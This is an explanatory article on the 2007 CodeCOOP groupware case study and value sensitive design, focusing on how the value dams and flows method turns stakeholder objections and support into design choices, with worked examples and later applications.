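# Value tensions in a corporation's groupware: the 2007 study by Miller, Friedman, Jancke and Gill

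## What problem did the study take up?

Groupware is software that a group of people uses to work together or share knowledge, such as email, shared calendars and videoconferencing. It also includes internal websites where a software company's engineers leave code for one another to reuse and answer one another's technical questions. Such a site helps the company only if employees contribute and ask questions, but doing so lets colleagues and managers see how well they program and what they don't know. If the site also counts contributions, managers can look at the count before annual reviews. Employees may well decide to stay away from the site for these reasons.

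In 2007 Jessica Miller, Batya Friedman, Gavin Jancke and Brian Gill published a case study of a groupware system in a large software corporation. Their paper, *Value Tensions in Design*, appeared in the proceedings of GROUP 2007, the International Conference on Supporting Group Work. It covers the system's design, its development and employees' use of it after release. The researchers asked how designers should proceed when people's concerns for reputation, privacy and awareness (knowing what colleagues are doing) conflict. In the University of Washington's *Value Sensitive Design Theory & Methods* (2009), Friedman's lab identifies the system as CodeCOOP and the corporation as Microsoft. The intended users were Microsoft Research employees who did engineering work.

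Friedman pioneered value sensitive design, the approach behind the study. She is a professor at the University of Washington's Information School and directs its Value Sensitive Design Research Lab. Friedman and Hendry's *Value Sensitive Design* (2019) names Miller as one of their former students. Gill, a mathematician at Seattle Pacific University, has been the lab's statistician since 2003, according to the University of Washington's *People* (2009), which lists Jancke as a collaborator from Microsoft Research. The lab presented the project as one of the first attempts to take value sensitive design into industry. The project therefore also tested whether university methods would work inside a firm, where the people whose values the researchers wanted to learn about reported to managers.

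### Why groupware often failed

Companies had a long record of investing in groupware that employees then ignored. Jonathan Grudin, in *Groupware and Social Dynamics* (1994), argued that many of the expensive failures had little to do with technical faults. Developers who had learned their trade on single-user programs, such as word processors and spreadsheets, did not understand what happens when a group has to use a program. The first of the eight challenges he set out for them is that groupware usually requires extra work from some people, who are often not the ones who benefit.

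His main example is automatic meeting scheduling. The person calling a meeting names the participants, and the program searches their electronic calendars for a time when all of them are free. This works only if everyone keeps a calendar up to date, because the program treats a blank hour as free. Managers and secretaries, who typically call the meetings, benefit. Individual contributors (staff who manage nobody) often kept no electronic calendar at the time, so the feature gave them extra work for someone else's benefit, and it went unused. An organisation that has bought an expensive mainframe system can hire data-entry staff or rewrite job descriptions to get the extra work done. Managers seldom do this for a small application, so it has to fit the way people already work.

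A store of code and answers has the same imbalance between who does the work and who benefits. The engineer who posts code has to clean it up, describe it and perhaps answer questions about it later, while the colleagues who find it don't have to write it themselves.

Even if the burden fell equally on everyone, the store could still stay empty. Grudin took this point from Markus and Connolly's model of databases to which people contribute voluntarily. The contributors face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by holding back, but everyone is worse off when all do so. Suppose that each of 21 engineers could post one useful piece of code, that posting takes an hour, and that each post saves every other engineer ten minutes. If all of them post, each spends 60 minutes and saves 200, a gain of 140. But an engineer who posts nothing while the other 20 do gains the full 200. Not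 posting saves an engineer an hour whatever the others do, so if each considers only their own time, nobody posts and the engineers miss out on the gain.

Groupware can expose employees to scrutiny as well as take up their time. Grudin also described a work management system in which any employee who reported a "priority problem" began to receive automatic requests to send progress reports to the chief executive. Employees stopped reporting problems. When the system alerted an administrator, employees wrote a program that periodically opened the files and changed the dates. The system was no longer much use, and the organisation eventually removed it. Filing a report took little effort, but employees were put off by who would read it. This exposure is closer than the extra work to the concerns of Miller and her colleagues.

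It also affects people of different ranks differently. In *Managerial Use and Emerging Norms*, Grudin found that individual contributors, managers and executives used software in distinct ways, and traced each group's pattern of use to its activities and incentives. A manager may see a list of who has answered the most questions as useful information, while the engineers on it may see it as a scoreboard.

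Grudin's 1994 article is an essay that draws on developers' experiences, accounts of short-lived products and other people's experiments. He did no fieldwork for it. In *Revisiting Grudin's eight challenges for developers of groupware technologies 30 years later*, Duckert and Bjørn reexamined his list using observations they made in 2023 in one department at each of two companies, an IT firm with 1,700 employees and an entertainment group with 6,600. They kept the main arguments of six challenges and rephrased the other two, which concern how software handles departures from the plan and how unobtrusive it is when people work alone.

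The mismatch between work and benefit remained. When some people joined meetings from home, those in the office did most of the work to get microphones, screens and cameras running, and one project manager started setting aside 15 extra minutes before every meeting to test the equipment. Critical mass, the need for enough users to make a system worth using, had become a problem of access. Everyone used the software their work required. But outside consultants kept one project's schedule in a tool that the company's own teams could not open, and two teams ended up with different dates for the same job in Norway.

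Both companies already depended on groupware when the fieldwork began, so Duckert and Bjørn could learn little about how staff adopt a new system. The nearest case was Workplace, Meta's social network for companies, which employees called "yet another platform" because Microsoft Teams already did most of the same things. A voluntary code store is similar, since people can do their jobs without it, and the older worry about whether anyone will use the software still applies in such cases.

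### Value sensitive design

Grudin's challenges explain why an engineer might ignore a code store. They are less help to a designer when one engineer wants her name on everything she contributes and another will ask questions only anonymously. Friedman developed value sensitive design in the 1990s as a systematic way to account for human values, including conflicts like this one, at every stage of a technology's design. According to Friedman and Hendry, Grudin himself attended the workshops in 1999 and 2000 where researchers worked out an agenda for the approach.

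In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) define a value as "what is important to people in their lives", emphasizing moral and ethical matters. This broad definition clearly covers privacy. It can also cover an engineer's wish to look competent in front of a manager, which is closer to self-interest but matters to people and raises questions of fairness once pay or promotion depends on it.

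Designers who follow the approach are also meant to consider people other than the system's users. A direct stakeholder uses the system. An indirect stakeholder never or rarely uses it but is still affected by it. The University of Washington lab gives the example of online court records. Lawyers, judges and journalists look the records up, while the people whose cases the records describe may never visit the site but can still suffer from what it reveals. With a code store, an engineer who searches for code is a direct stakeholder. If a colleague posts some of her old code without asking, she is an indirect stakeholder in that posting, whether or not she ever opens the site. A team leader who doesn't use the site is also an indirect stakeholder if an engineer on the team spends afternoons answering other teams' questions.

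A value tension is a conflict between values, within one person or between people or groups, that a design choice brings out. One such choice is whether to print names beside questions and answers. An engineer may want credit for her answers but prefer to ask questions anonymously, which is a tension within one person. Her colleagues may want to know who is asking so that they can answer at the right level, so her privacy conflicts with their awareness. Leaving names off protects privacy but denies credit to anyone who hoped to build a reputation by being helpful.

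Designers can also expect a tension that turns out not to exist. *‘Today’ Messages* reports a field study of short status emails that members of six small work groups sent each day for six weeks. The researchers used value sensitive design to look for effects on privacy, accountability and trust. They expected people to worry about privacy and accountability, but the group members had no significant concerns about either. These were small teams writing to their own members, whereas a question asked in a large corporation may reach strangers. Still, the result is a good reason to ask people what worries them before designing around assumed concerns.

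Value sensitive design combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, and designers go back and forth between them as results come in. A conceptual investigation is a philosophical analysis of the values and issues involved. For a code store, designers might consider whether an employer that encourages people to ask questions may fairly hold those questions against them. An empirical investigation studies people and their setting through surveys, interviews, observation or logs of use. Here, designers might study how many employees would stop asking questions if their managers could read them. A technical investigation examines an existing product or a new design. Designers might check whether the site can hide an asker's name and still let a colleague send a follow-up question.

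The three kinds of investigation are not sharply separated in practice. *Integrating Technical with Other Investigations* is a handout for a University of Washington course that Friedman taught with Alan Borning, a computer scientist there. It classes the 2007 study's data on users' views as empirical and its decisions about features as technical. It also classes the work on managerial policy for the system as empirical, although writing a policy is as much an act of design as writing software. The handout's writer admits to not knowing where a threat analysis from another project belongs.

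More important for the study, designers can help shape managerial policy. Friedman and colleagues hold that people shape technologies and technologies in turn shape how people live and work, so designers should consider a system's features together with the policies and norms that govern its use. They call this the co-evolution of technology and social structure. Grudin had made a similar suggestion in 1994, when he advised developers to design the process of using groupware along with the groupware itself, so that every member of the group would benefit. This matters in a corporation because, although software can hide how many questions an employee has asked, only management can promise to leave that number out of a performance review.

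### Whose values count

Friedman and colleagues advise designers to distinguish between the different sources of values in a project. A project may have explicitly agreed to support some values, perhaps as a condition of its funding or after a public process. Designers bring their own personal and professional values, which the project may not have committed to supporting. Stakeholders also have values, and different groups of stakeholders may disagree.

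Friedman and colleagues give the example of a large computer simulation that planners use to compare policies on land use and transport. Its designers leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project was committed to representing a range of concerns even-handedly, including economic development. The team held regular design reviews to check that the project's stated values, and not just the designers' own, received proper attention.

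A company can divide along similar lines. Management may pay for a code store because it wants engineers to stop writing the same code twice, so sharing becomes the project's official value. A designer may care more or less about privacy than the brief requires. Engineers may be glad to share code but not want a public count of how often each of them does it. Each of these positions is reasonable, but a designer who mistakes one for another, for example by assuming that engineers want recognition because management wants to give it, can build a feature that keeps people away.

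The parties also have unequal power. An engineer who tells researchers that she would resent a contribution count may be objecting to something her manager asked for. Friedman and colleagues note that low-level employees often have little control over the design or use of the systems that affect them, and advise designers to make it as safe as possible for these employees to contribute ideas and concerns. They add that explicit project values can help by giving designers grounds for considering people with little power. Inside a corporation, that help depends on whether management has agreed to those values.

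## What did the researchers do, and what did they find?

CodeCOOP was an internal web application with two parts, one where employees could post and search for code, and another where they could ask questions, reply to them and search past exchanges. An email digest kept the flow of requests manageable. According to the University of Washington lab, the system was meant to help engineers at Microsoft Research share information and to build a community among them. These goals don't always go together, because people can use code without knowing who wrote it, but it is hard to build a community among people who never learn one another's names.

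Even basic functions affected how exposed an employee was. Searching old questions saves an engineer from asking one that a colleague has already answered. But a question she asked in her first month may still turn up three years later, when a new manager searches for the same topic. A digest spares people a separate email for every request, but it can also show her question to colleagues who would never have opened the site.

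### Consulting the employees

According to the University of Washington course handout, the researchers gathered data on employees' views and values, used it to decide which features to build, developed managerial policy alongside those features, and evaluated the system once it was in use. To choose among possible features and policies, they used value dams and flows, dropping options that even a few people strongly opposed and favouring those that many liked.

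Jancke, the team member who worked at the company, had worked with Grudin on a 2001 paper about the technical and social issues of linking public spaces. The University of Washington lab cites that paper as part of its evidence that human values play a part in whether people adopt groupware.

The lab's project page, the handout and Friedman and colleagues' 2017 summaries of the study all leave out how many employees were consulted, what they were asked and what percentage objected to each option. These accounts therefore explain how the researchers reached their decisions, but not how strongly the employees' answers supported those decisions.

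Friedman and colleagues describe how researchers generally ask about values, but don't tie the techniques to this study. An interviewer typically asks whether it is all right or not all right for a technology to have some feature, and then asks why. To explore a tension, the interviewer can describe two people with opposing views and ask whose view is closer to the participant's own. For example, the interviewer might tell an engineer that some people want names beside questions because names help them write a suitable answer, while others would stop asking if their names appeared. The engineer may find this easier to answer frankly than a direct question about whether she is afraid of looking incompetent.

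Another technique is to ask a series of questions that change one detail at a time. In a study of public records, researchers asked people how comfortable they would be with searches by state, then by city, and so on down to a person's full name. For a system like CodeCOOP, a similar series might ask an engineer how she would feel if a count of her questions were visible only to her, to her team, to her manager or to the whole company. She might accept the first two and refuse the others, which a single question about whether she minds being counted would not reveal.

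### What each group could gain or lose

Friedman and colleagues list the values in conflict as reputation, privacy and awareness in one summary of the study, and as privacy, anonymity and reputation in another. Awareness and anonymity both depend on whether colleagues know who is asking. The summaries don't report what individual employees said about these values, so the examples below are illustrations rather than findings.

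Contributors could gain a reputation. An engineer whose code other teams rely on becomes known outside her own group, which may help her get a new project or a promotion. In a 2006 survey of 168 corporate wiki users, respondents named enhanced reputation as one of the benefits of using a wiki at work, which supports the idea that credit matters to contributors. However, the survey covered people who already used wikis, so it can't show how many of their colleagues stayed away because they feared for their reputations. Wiki contributors are also usually displaying knowledge, unlike people who post questions, who are admitting they lack it.

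The credit one engineer gets for posting code can put another at a disadvantage, even if the other has done nothing on the site. If two engineers do equally good work but one is on a confidential project, she can't post her code for everyone to see, while the other can. A manager who uses the site to judge who is productive will underrate her.

Anonymity could help people asking questions, particularly if they were new or thought they should already know the answer, but it disadvantages those who reply. An expert who can't tell a beginner from a specialist may write an answer that doesn't suit the asker, or spend an hour on a long one that the asker didn't need. Anonymity also makes it harder for the asker to return the favour, which matters if the site is supposed to build a community.

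Managers could use the site to learn who knew what, which would help them find someone for a team that was stuck. But an employee could not know whether her manager would also use it to judge her.

The designers needed people to use the system, and the University of Washington lab says that the project looked particularly at how to design incentives for this. A reward for contributing can become pressure on employees to contribute. If most of a team posts code because it counts towards a bonus, an engineer who would rather not post has to explain herself. The designers would see more activity on the site and could easily take it as a sign that employees were happy.

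### Features and policies together

The researchers responded with technical features and managerial policies. The features included anonymous posting and feedback on frequency of use. The policies covered how, if at all, the company would reward contributors in annual performance reviews. Friedman and colleagues say the features and policies worked together to address the concerns of both contributors and question askers about their reputations. They don't say who could see the usage figures or what management finally decided about the reviews.

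Feedback on use gives contributors a better idea of how much they have helped than a count of posts does. Suppose one engineer posts two pieces of code that colleagues use 40 times each, while another posts 20 pieces that nobody uses. A count of posts would rank the second engineer higher, even though colleagues have used only the first engineer's code. A count of uses is still a crude measure, because a piece of code that only three people ever need might save each of them a month.

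The software's design could not determine how the figures would be used. If managers were free to use them in reviews, an engineer might post whatever was likely to be popular and neglect more specialised work. She would also have to choose between posting anonymously and getting credit in her review, because a manager can't reward a contribution without knowing whose it is. And if only one person in the building worked on a particular compiler, colleagues could guess who had asked about it even if the question was anonymous.

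A policy without the features would have had different gaps. Management could promise that no one's questions would count against them, but a manager who has read ten elementary questions from the same engineer can't easily forget them when reviewing her performance. The promise also wouldn't bind the engineer's colleagues, whose opinion of her may matter just as much to her. If management promised to reward useful contributions but had no usage figures, managers would have to rely on what contributors told them or what they happened to notice themselves.

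The researchers relied on co-evolution, working on the software and the policies at the same time, because decisions about the software can limit which policies are possible later. The University of Washington lab gives the example of online information whose source is uncertain. If the underlying communication protocols can't attach a source to content, anyone who builds on them will have difficulty adding one. Similarly, if a question-and-answer site's database stores the asker's name and the site merely hides it on the page, an administrator can still look it up, so a promise of anonymity depends on the administrator's conduct. If the database never stores the name, the promise is safer, but the system can't email the asker when a reply arrives, and she can't claim credit later if the question proves valuable.

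A policy can also shape the software. In another industry project, at Intel, Friedman and her collaborators wrote a privacy addendum to an open source licence for a system that tracked the location of mobile phones. According to the University of Washington handout, they identified the protections users needed, wrote them into the licence as legal text, and then derived the software's requirements from it. CodeCOOP's policy was the employer's own, which makes it easier to introduce but also to withdraw. A new head of department could decide to count contributions after all, and employees who had posted under the old policy would already have left a record.

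### After release

The subtitle of the 2007 paper, as the lab lists it in the University of Washington's *Publications*, refers to the system's "design, development, and appropriation". Appropriation is how people take up a system and fit it to their own work after its release, which may include uses its designers didn't intend. For instance, experts might post anonymously to avoid follow-up questions, although the designers meant anonymity for beginners. A team might agree to send every question through one senior member whose reputation isn't at risk. A survey carried out before release wouldn't reveal either use, because employees only discover such uses once they have the system.

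Friedman and colleagues describe a conflict between values and technology in an ecovillage, a community organised around living sustainably. Members came to use email for their shared affairs. This sometimes conflicted with their commitment to equal access to information, because some of them had limited incomes or little skill with computers. The researcher found the problem through long involvement with the community. Friedman and colleagues add that the balance among people's values can change over time. For example, an engineer who wants anonymity as a new employee may want her name on everything once she is an expert.

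The researchers carried out what the University of Washington handout calls a value sensitive evaluation of CodeCOOP's deployment. According to the handout, the project demonstrated that value sensitive design can succeed in industry, and Friedman and colleagues describe a successful balance among reputation, privacy and awareness. But these later accounts don't report how long the deployment lasted, how many employees used the system, how often they posted anonymously or what they told the evaluators. The favourable verdict also comes from Friedman and people who worked with her, who had a stake in the method.

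A site can balance values well and still get little use. Employees might have no complaint about how it treats their privacy but ignore it because asking the person at the next desk is quicker. *'Today' Messages* examined benefits, drawbacks and changes in how groups worked, as well as effects on values. It found that the daily emails made group members more aware of one another's work, with only minor drawbacks. An evaluation of CodeCOOP would need the same range of evidence to support a claim that it served its users well.

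The lab described the project as a proof of concept, and one completed case is enough to show that researchers and a corporation can use value sensitive design from consulting employees through to evaluating a released system. But even with full usage figures, one system in one company could not show that value sensitive design made employees more likely to use CodeCOOP than they would have been if a conventional team had built it.

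Suppose that 40 per cent of the intended users had posted something within six months. The reason might have been the anonymous option, the policy on reviews, encouragement from management or simply a need for the code. Employees might also have liked the site more because someone had asked for their opinion. To separate the effect of the review policy from the rest, the company could have released the system to two similar departments and introduced the policy in only one. If 40 per cent posted in that department and 38 per cent in the other, the policy probably made little difference. If only 15 per cent posted in the other, the policy would look much more important, although two departments can differ for many other reasons.

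The result might also depend on the workplace studied. CodeCOOP's intended users were engineers in a research organisation, who may be more used to sharing unfinished work than engineers in a product group with a shipping date. In a company where managers rank employees against one another, an engineer has more reason to hide what she doesn't know and less reason to help a rival. The same features and policies could draw quite different objections there, so another company would have to consult its own employees before copying them.

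## How do value dams and flows turn opinions into design choices?

Employees rarely agree about every feature. Designers may build nothing if they wait for options that nobody dislikes, and building whatever most people like may drive the others away. Miller and her colleagues introduced value dams and flows to deal with this problem. Friedman and colleagues describe the method as a way to narrow down the options and settle tensions between values at important points in a project.

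A value dam is a design option that designers remove because some stakeholders, even if only a small percentage, strongly object to it. A value flow is a remaining option that designers emphasize because a good percentage of stakeholders find it appealing. Either can be a software feature or a policy on how people use the software.

### The procedure

Designers list the options, then find out what share of stakeholders strongly object to each one and what share find it appealing. They remove the dams, then give prominence to the flows among the remaining options.

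In symbols, let o(i) be the share of stakeholders who strongly object to option i, and s(i) the share who find it appealing. Let D be the dam threshold, the percentage of strong objectors at which designers remove an option, and F the percentage of supporters at which they promote one. Then:

- if o(i) ≥ D, remove option i;
- if o(i) < D and s(i) ≥ F, promote option i;
- if o(i) < D and s(i) < F, allow option i without promoting it.

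Designers might promote an option by switching it on by default or putting it on the site's front page. If they only want to allow an option, they might put it in a settings menu or build it only if they have time.

Strong objections take priority over approval, so designers remove an option that 80 per cent of people like if 15 per cent strongly object to it. *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (Chen and Zhu, 2019) summarises the method more loosely, saying that designers remove an option because a small percentage strongly object, or accept one because a certain portion react favourably. That leaves it unclear what to do with an option that draws both reactions, or neither. In Friedman and colleagues' version, designers remove an option that draws both and keep one that draws neither, without making it prominent.

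The percentages depend on what the designers ask. Friedman and Hendry prefer to ask how a specific feature affects a particular value. In their example, people rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree that they would be less inclined to trust an anonymous reply to a question. Friedman and Hendry have found it less useful to have people balance two values in the abstract, for example by moving a slider between reputation and trust.

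Someone's answer to that question doesn't necessarily show whether they object to the feature. An engineer may strongly agree that she would trust anonymous replies less and still want the site to allow them, because she would like to post some herself. Designers therefore have to either decide which answers count as strong objections, preferably before they see the results, or ask people directly whether they object to the feature.

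Designers also have to decide whether to combine objections that people make for different reasons. Suppose six employees in a hundred strongly object to anonymous replies because they wouldn't trust them, and five others object because nobody would get credit for a good answer. Neither group reaches 10 per cent, but together they make 11 per cent. Combining them seems right, since all 11 object to the same feature. Friedman and Hendry make a similar point about agreement. If one person wants a system that runs household appliances at off-peak times because it saves money, and another wants it because it saves energy, designers can build it without deciding which reason is better.

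### An invented example

Friedman and colleagues report that researchers have used a dam threshold of roughly 7 to 10 per cent, and call the choice of a suitable figure an open research question. They don't say which figure the CodeCOOP team used. They give no number for flows, only "a good percentage". Friedman and Hendry repeated the range two years later and still called the question open.

In this invented example, a company asks all 100 of its engineers about four options for a code-sharing site, and the designers set the flow threshold at 50 per cent.

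| Option | Like it | Strongly object | Dam threshold of 10% | Dam threshold of 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always show askers' names | 60 | 15 | Remove | Remove |
| Let askers choose to be anonymous | 55 | 4 | Promote | Promote |
| Show how often colleagues use each piece of code | 40 | 3 | Allow | Allow |
| Publish a monthly list of top contributors | 62 | 8 | Promote | Remove |

The list of top contributors is the most popular of the four. The designers would put it on the front page at a threshold of 10 per cent and drop it at 7 per cent, both within the range that researchers have used. A team that picks its threshold after seeing these results can get whichever answer it prefers.

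Usage counts have the fewest objectors but fall short of 50 supporters, so the designers allow them without promoting them. The University of Washington lab's page on CodeCOOP gives an earlier definition of value flows, as features or policies that support the values of stakeholders who might otherwise gain little from the system. If the 40 engineers who like usage counts are the ones who post most of the code, the counts may be their main reward. Under that definition, the designers should then promote the counts, even though most engineers have no interest in them. The earlier definition deals more directly with Grudin's imbalance between work and benefit, but the later one is easier to apply because designers only have to count supporters.

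The table also treats each option separately, while employees get the whole package. Three engineers object to usage counts when they imagine colleagues seeing the numbers. If management also rewards heavily used code in annual reviews, 20 might object to the combination. Four options that can each be included or left out make 16 possible packages, too many to ask about each. But designers can at least ask about features and policies that plainly affect each other, such as a count and the rule on who may use it.

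### Why a few objectors can outweigh a majority

A majority vote on the same numbers would favour always showing names, which 60 engineers like, over optional anonymity, which 55 like. Some engineers like both, although the site can have only one. The vote doesn't measure how strongly the other 40 feel about names, so the result would be the same whether none of them minded or all of them refused to use the site.

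Averaging people's ratings partly accounts for how strongly they feel. Suppose everyone rates each option from 1 to 5, with strong objectors giving 1, supporters 4 and everyone else 3. Names average 3.30, usage counts 3.34, the list of contributors 3.46 and optional anonymity 3.47. Anonymity now scores higher than names. But names still score above the midpoint of 3, so a team that kept every option above the midpoint would keep names if it hadn't thought of anonymity. Each strong objector lowers the total by two points and each supporter raises it by one, so 30 strong objectors would cancel out the 60 supporters.

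The average also depends on how enthusiastic the supporters are. If the engineers who like names gave them 5, while those who like anonymity still gave it 4, names would average 3.90 and anonymity 3.47, even though the 15 objectors would be just as unhappy. A dam threshold rules out an option once enough people strongly object, however enthusiastic its supporters are.

The University of Washington lab gives a practical reason for this asymmetry. It says a dam provokes strong negative reactions in a small but significant part of the population, enough to put the system's adoption at risk. If 15 engineers stop asking questions because their names would appear, the site loses their questions and the answers others would have found later, while the 60 who like seeing names may gain only a little convenience.

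There is also a moral reason, which is that serious harm to a few people can matter more than a small benefit to many. The practical and moral reasons don't always apply to the same people. An engineer may strongly object when a colleague posts her old code without asking. If she never uses the site, the site loses no users over her objection, so on practical grounds alone the designers could ignore it. Friedman and colleagues' later definition covers strong objections from stakeholders in general and doesn't mention adoption, so under it her objection counts as much as a user's.

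If the concern is adoption, the threshold should differ between systems. Grudin's meeting scheduler works only when everyone keeps a calendar. If 8 per cent of staff refuse to keep one and each meeting brings together ten people at random, about 57 per cent of meetings will include at least one person without a calendar. The same rate of refusal does much less damage to a code store, because the other 92 per cent can still share code with one another. A scheduler may therefore need a dam threshold well below 8 per cent, while a code store could work with a higher one. If the concern is harm, the threshold should depend on how bad the harm is. Designers have good reason to remove a feature that could lead to even 2 per cent of employees losing their jobs, however many colleagues would still use the site.

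An overall percentage can also hide strong objections within one group. Suppose that 15 of the 100 engineers are new, and that six of them strongly object to a feature and nobody else does. Only 6 per cent of all the engineers strongly object, so the feature passes at either threshold, but 40 per cent of the new engineers do. Designers can check for this by also calculating the percentage for each group of stakeholders. Small groups make this difficult, since a single objector in a group of five is already 20 per cent. Friedman and Hendry acknowledge that their account of stakeholders gives no principled way to weigh different groups' interests, so the designers have to judge which groups should be able to block an option on their own.

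### How chance affects the result

The invented company asked all 100 of its engineers. A larger company would probably ask only some of its employees, so the options that survive would depend partly on who happened to be asked.

Suppose that 8 per cent of a large company's employees strongly object to an option, and the designers survey 50 employees chosen at random. With a dam threshold of 10 per cent, the option should survive, but five objectors in the sample are enough to remove it. The chance of drawing five or more is about 37 per cent. If the designers asked about ten such options, they could expect to remove three or four of them by mistake.

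The opposite mistake is also common. If 12 per cent of employees strongly object to an option, designers should drop the option, but a survey of 50 will include four objectors or fewer, below the 10 per cent threshold, about 27 per cent of the time. A survey of 400 is much more reliable. If 8 per cent of employees strongly object, a survey of that size will reach the threshold only about 9 per cent of the time.

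Samples in this kind of research can be far smaller than 50. Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010), in *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, applied a version of dams and flows to security systems for implanted heart devices after interviewing 13 patients. One patient in 13 is 7.7 per cent, so a threshold of 7 per cent would let a single patient remove an option, while a threshold of 10 per cent would require two. If 8 per cent of all such patients strongly objected to a system, a random sample of 13 would have about a one in three chance of including none of them. Interviews with 13 people can reveal why someone would refuse a device, but they can't show whether the share who would refuse is closer to 3 per cent or 15 per cent.

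These calculations assume that the people who answer are a random sample, which may not be true in a workplace. An engineer who worries that her manager will see her questions may not reply to the survey, for fear that her manager will see her answers too. If ten objectors in a hundred can block a feature, people who mildly dislike it also have a reason to exaggerate and report a strong objection.

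When results fall near the threshold, designers can survey more people or ask the objectors how the feature would affect them. If they still can't tell, it makes sense to compare the consequences of wrongly including the feature with those of wrongly leaving it out. A company that wrongly drops a list of top contributors can add it next year, but it can't make colleagues forget the names it wrongly published beside employees' questions.

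### When no option survives

When designers remove an option, employees get whatever replaces it, and some may object to that too. Designers should therefore ask employees about leaving a feature out, along with the other options.

Suppose another company of 100 engineers is considering usage counts. If the site shows the counts to everyone, 14 strongly object because they don't want a public scoreboard. If only managers can see them, 18 strongly object. If the site has no counts, 11 strongly object because they would have no way to prove that many teams use their code. With a dam threshold of 10 per cent, the designers have to reject all three options, although the site must either have counts or not. If they had asked only about the first two, they would have left the counts out and never learned of the 11 objectors.

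Value dams can rule out every option even if most people are content. With three options and a threshold of 10 per cent, 30 objectors out of 100 are enough if a different ten object to each option. At 7 per cent, 21 are enough. A lower threshold protects smaller groups of objectors but makes it more likely that the designers will have nothing left to build.

The designers then have to invent another option. The site could show each engineer her own counts and let her decide whether to include them in her annual review. That might satisfy the people who want proof of their work without creating a scoreboard, but it might fail if engineers expect managers to think badly of anyone who leaves the counts out. The designers would have to ask employees about the new option and count the objections again.

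The reasons for an objection can suggest design changes to try. Friedman and Hendry give the example of an older person who dislikes a video monitoring system because, although the family may be told that there are visitors, the person doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. A system that reported a visit without showing the visitor might meet that objection. A designer who knew only that the person objected would probably have dropped the system. Friedman and Hendry therefore advise designers to treat tensions between values as constraints on the design, and usually not as a choice of one value over the other. They also warn that resolving one tension can create another. For example, a local network with no wireless or internet connection can serve both privacy and security, but people may find it impractical to access.

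When a single new option can't satisfy everyone, designers can offer several. Denning and colleagues extended dams and flows this way, suggesting multiple systems that complement one another, but noted that offering a choice complicates usability, regulation and cost. The approach suits a personal device better than a shared site, because two patients can have different security systems without affecting each other, while one engineer's anonymous posts affect all her colleagues.

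If nothing resolves a tension, Friedman and Hendry suggest pausing the design so that better ideas can emerge or circumstances can change. They leave the final decision to the designer. Pausing is also a decision, because engineers who need help have to go without the site while the designers wait.

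## How has the method been used since, and what do critics say?

In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues list three foundational studies that used value dams and flows: the CodeCOOP study and two from 2010, one on security for implanted heart devices and one on phones that let parents track their teenagers. Friedman and Gill worked on all three, so early experience with the method comes largely from one circle of researchers. A Google Scholar search for "value sensitive design" in 2017 returned over 3,500 works, but the survey lists 14 methods, and a paper can cite the approach without using this one.

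### Security for implanted heart devices

Some pacemakers and implanted defibrillators communicate wirelessly with a doctor's equipment. In 2008 researchers showed that someone with cheap home-made equipment could change the settings of one defibrillator model or make it deliver a large shock. A password would keep strangers out, but it might also keep out emergency staff, who have to switch a defibrillator off before operating so that it doesn't shock the patient by accident. Denning and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of protection patients would accept.

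The researchers interviewed 13 patients, with an average age of 68, at a Boston clinic. They showed the patients rough models of eight security systems and asked which ones they liked, disliked and would choose. Eleven patients gave answers that the researchers could classify.

| Security system | Liked (of 11) | Disliked (of 11) | Would choose (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracelet engraved with a password | 0 | 3 | 0 |
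| Visible tattoo of a password | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Password tattoo that shows only under ultraviolet light | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Wristband that blocks strangers while the patient wears it | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| The same wristband with emergency calls and magnet warnings | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| The same wristband with an extra function the patient picks | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Implant that detects an emergency and opens access | 3 | 2 | 3 |
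| Device that medical staff hold against the patient's body | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If the researchers had treated every dislike as a strong objection, a dam threshold of 7 or 10 per cent would have left only the device that staff hold against the body, which only three patients liked. They looked instead for a set of systems from which each patient could choose. They started with that device, because nobody disliked it, and added the emergency wristband, because five patients liked it. With both on offer, seven of the 11 patients had something they liked.

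The implant that detects emergencies had fewer opponents than the wristband. But patients tended to rate it much as they rated the staff's device (the correlation was 0.51, where 1 means that two sets of ratings rank patients identically), so it would mostly have pleased people who already had an option. The ultraviolet tattoo was a better third choice despite its poor ratings, because both patients who liked it liked neither of the other two systems. Adding it raised the total to nine.

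Denning and colleagues required only that every patient have at least one system they didn't dislike. They kept both the wristband and the ultraviolet tattoo, although three patients disliked each one. Friedman and colleagues therefore oversimplified when they later wrote that the method served to eliminate approaches that patients found objectionable. Giving patients different systems also has a drawback in emergencies, because staff would have to work out which system an unconscious patient had before they could reach the implant.

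### Phones that let parents track teenagers

Czeskis, Dermendjieva and colleagues (2010), in *Parenting from the Pocket*, asked what safety technology, if any, designers should build for teenagers. They first wrote roughly 20 short fictional scenarios. In one, a father secretly installs a tracking app on his 14-year-old son's phone. He finds nothing wrong, but he learns a good deal about his son's best friend, including things the friend's own parents probably don't know. The friend is an indirect stakeholder, and nobody asked whether he minded. The son then catches his father looking, throws the phone away and stops talking to him.

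The researchers then interviewed nine teenagers and their parents, 18 people in all. Their answers differed significantly depending on whether the information concerned the teenager's inner state, such as mood, or surroundings, such as location. They also depended on whether there was an emergency and whether anyone notified the teenager. Those distinctions alone produce eight combinations, and someone who accepts one may refuse another, so a designer who asked only whether tracking is acceptable would have missed these differences.

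According to Friedman and colleagues, the team used dams and flows to identify when a phone should not collect certain data about teenagers and pass it to their parents. Applying the dam to a kind of data in particular circumstances is more precise than dropping a whole feature, but it makes the software harder to build. Czeskis and colleagues describe the main technical difficulty as protecting a teenager's information strongly on ordinary days while releasing it immediately in an emergency.

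With so few participants, the result can depend on whether a team counts teenagers separately from their parents. One teenager who strongly objects is 5.6 per cent of all 18 participants, which is below the usual thresholds for ruling anything out, but 11.1 per cent of the teenagers.

### From counting to discussion

Researchers at Imperial College London have since changed the method more radically. *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot, 2024) sets out workshop activities for designing conversational agents, such as chatbots. In one activity, future users and other outsiders identify and rank the values behind scenarios they have written, while the development team turns those scenarios into requirements. The two groups then meet to discuss any tensions, modify the requirements and agree on which ones "pass the dam".

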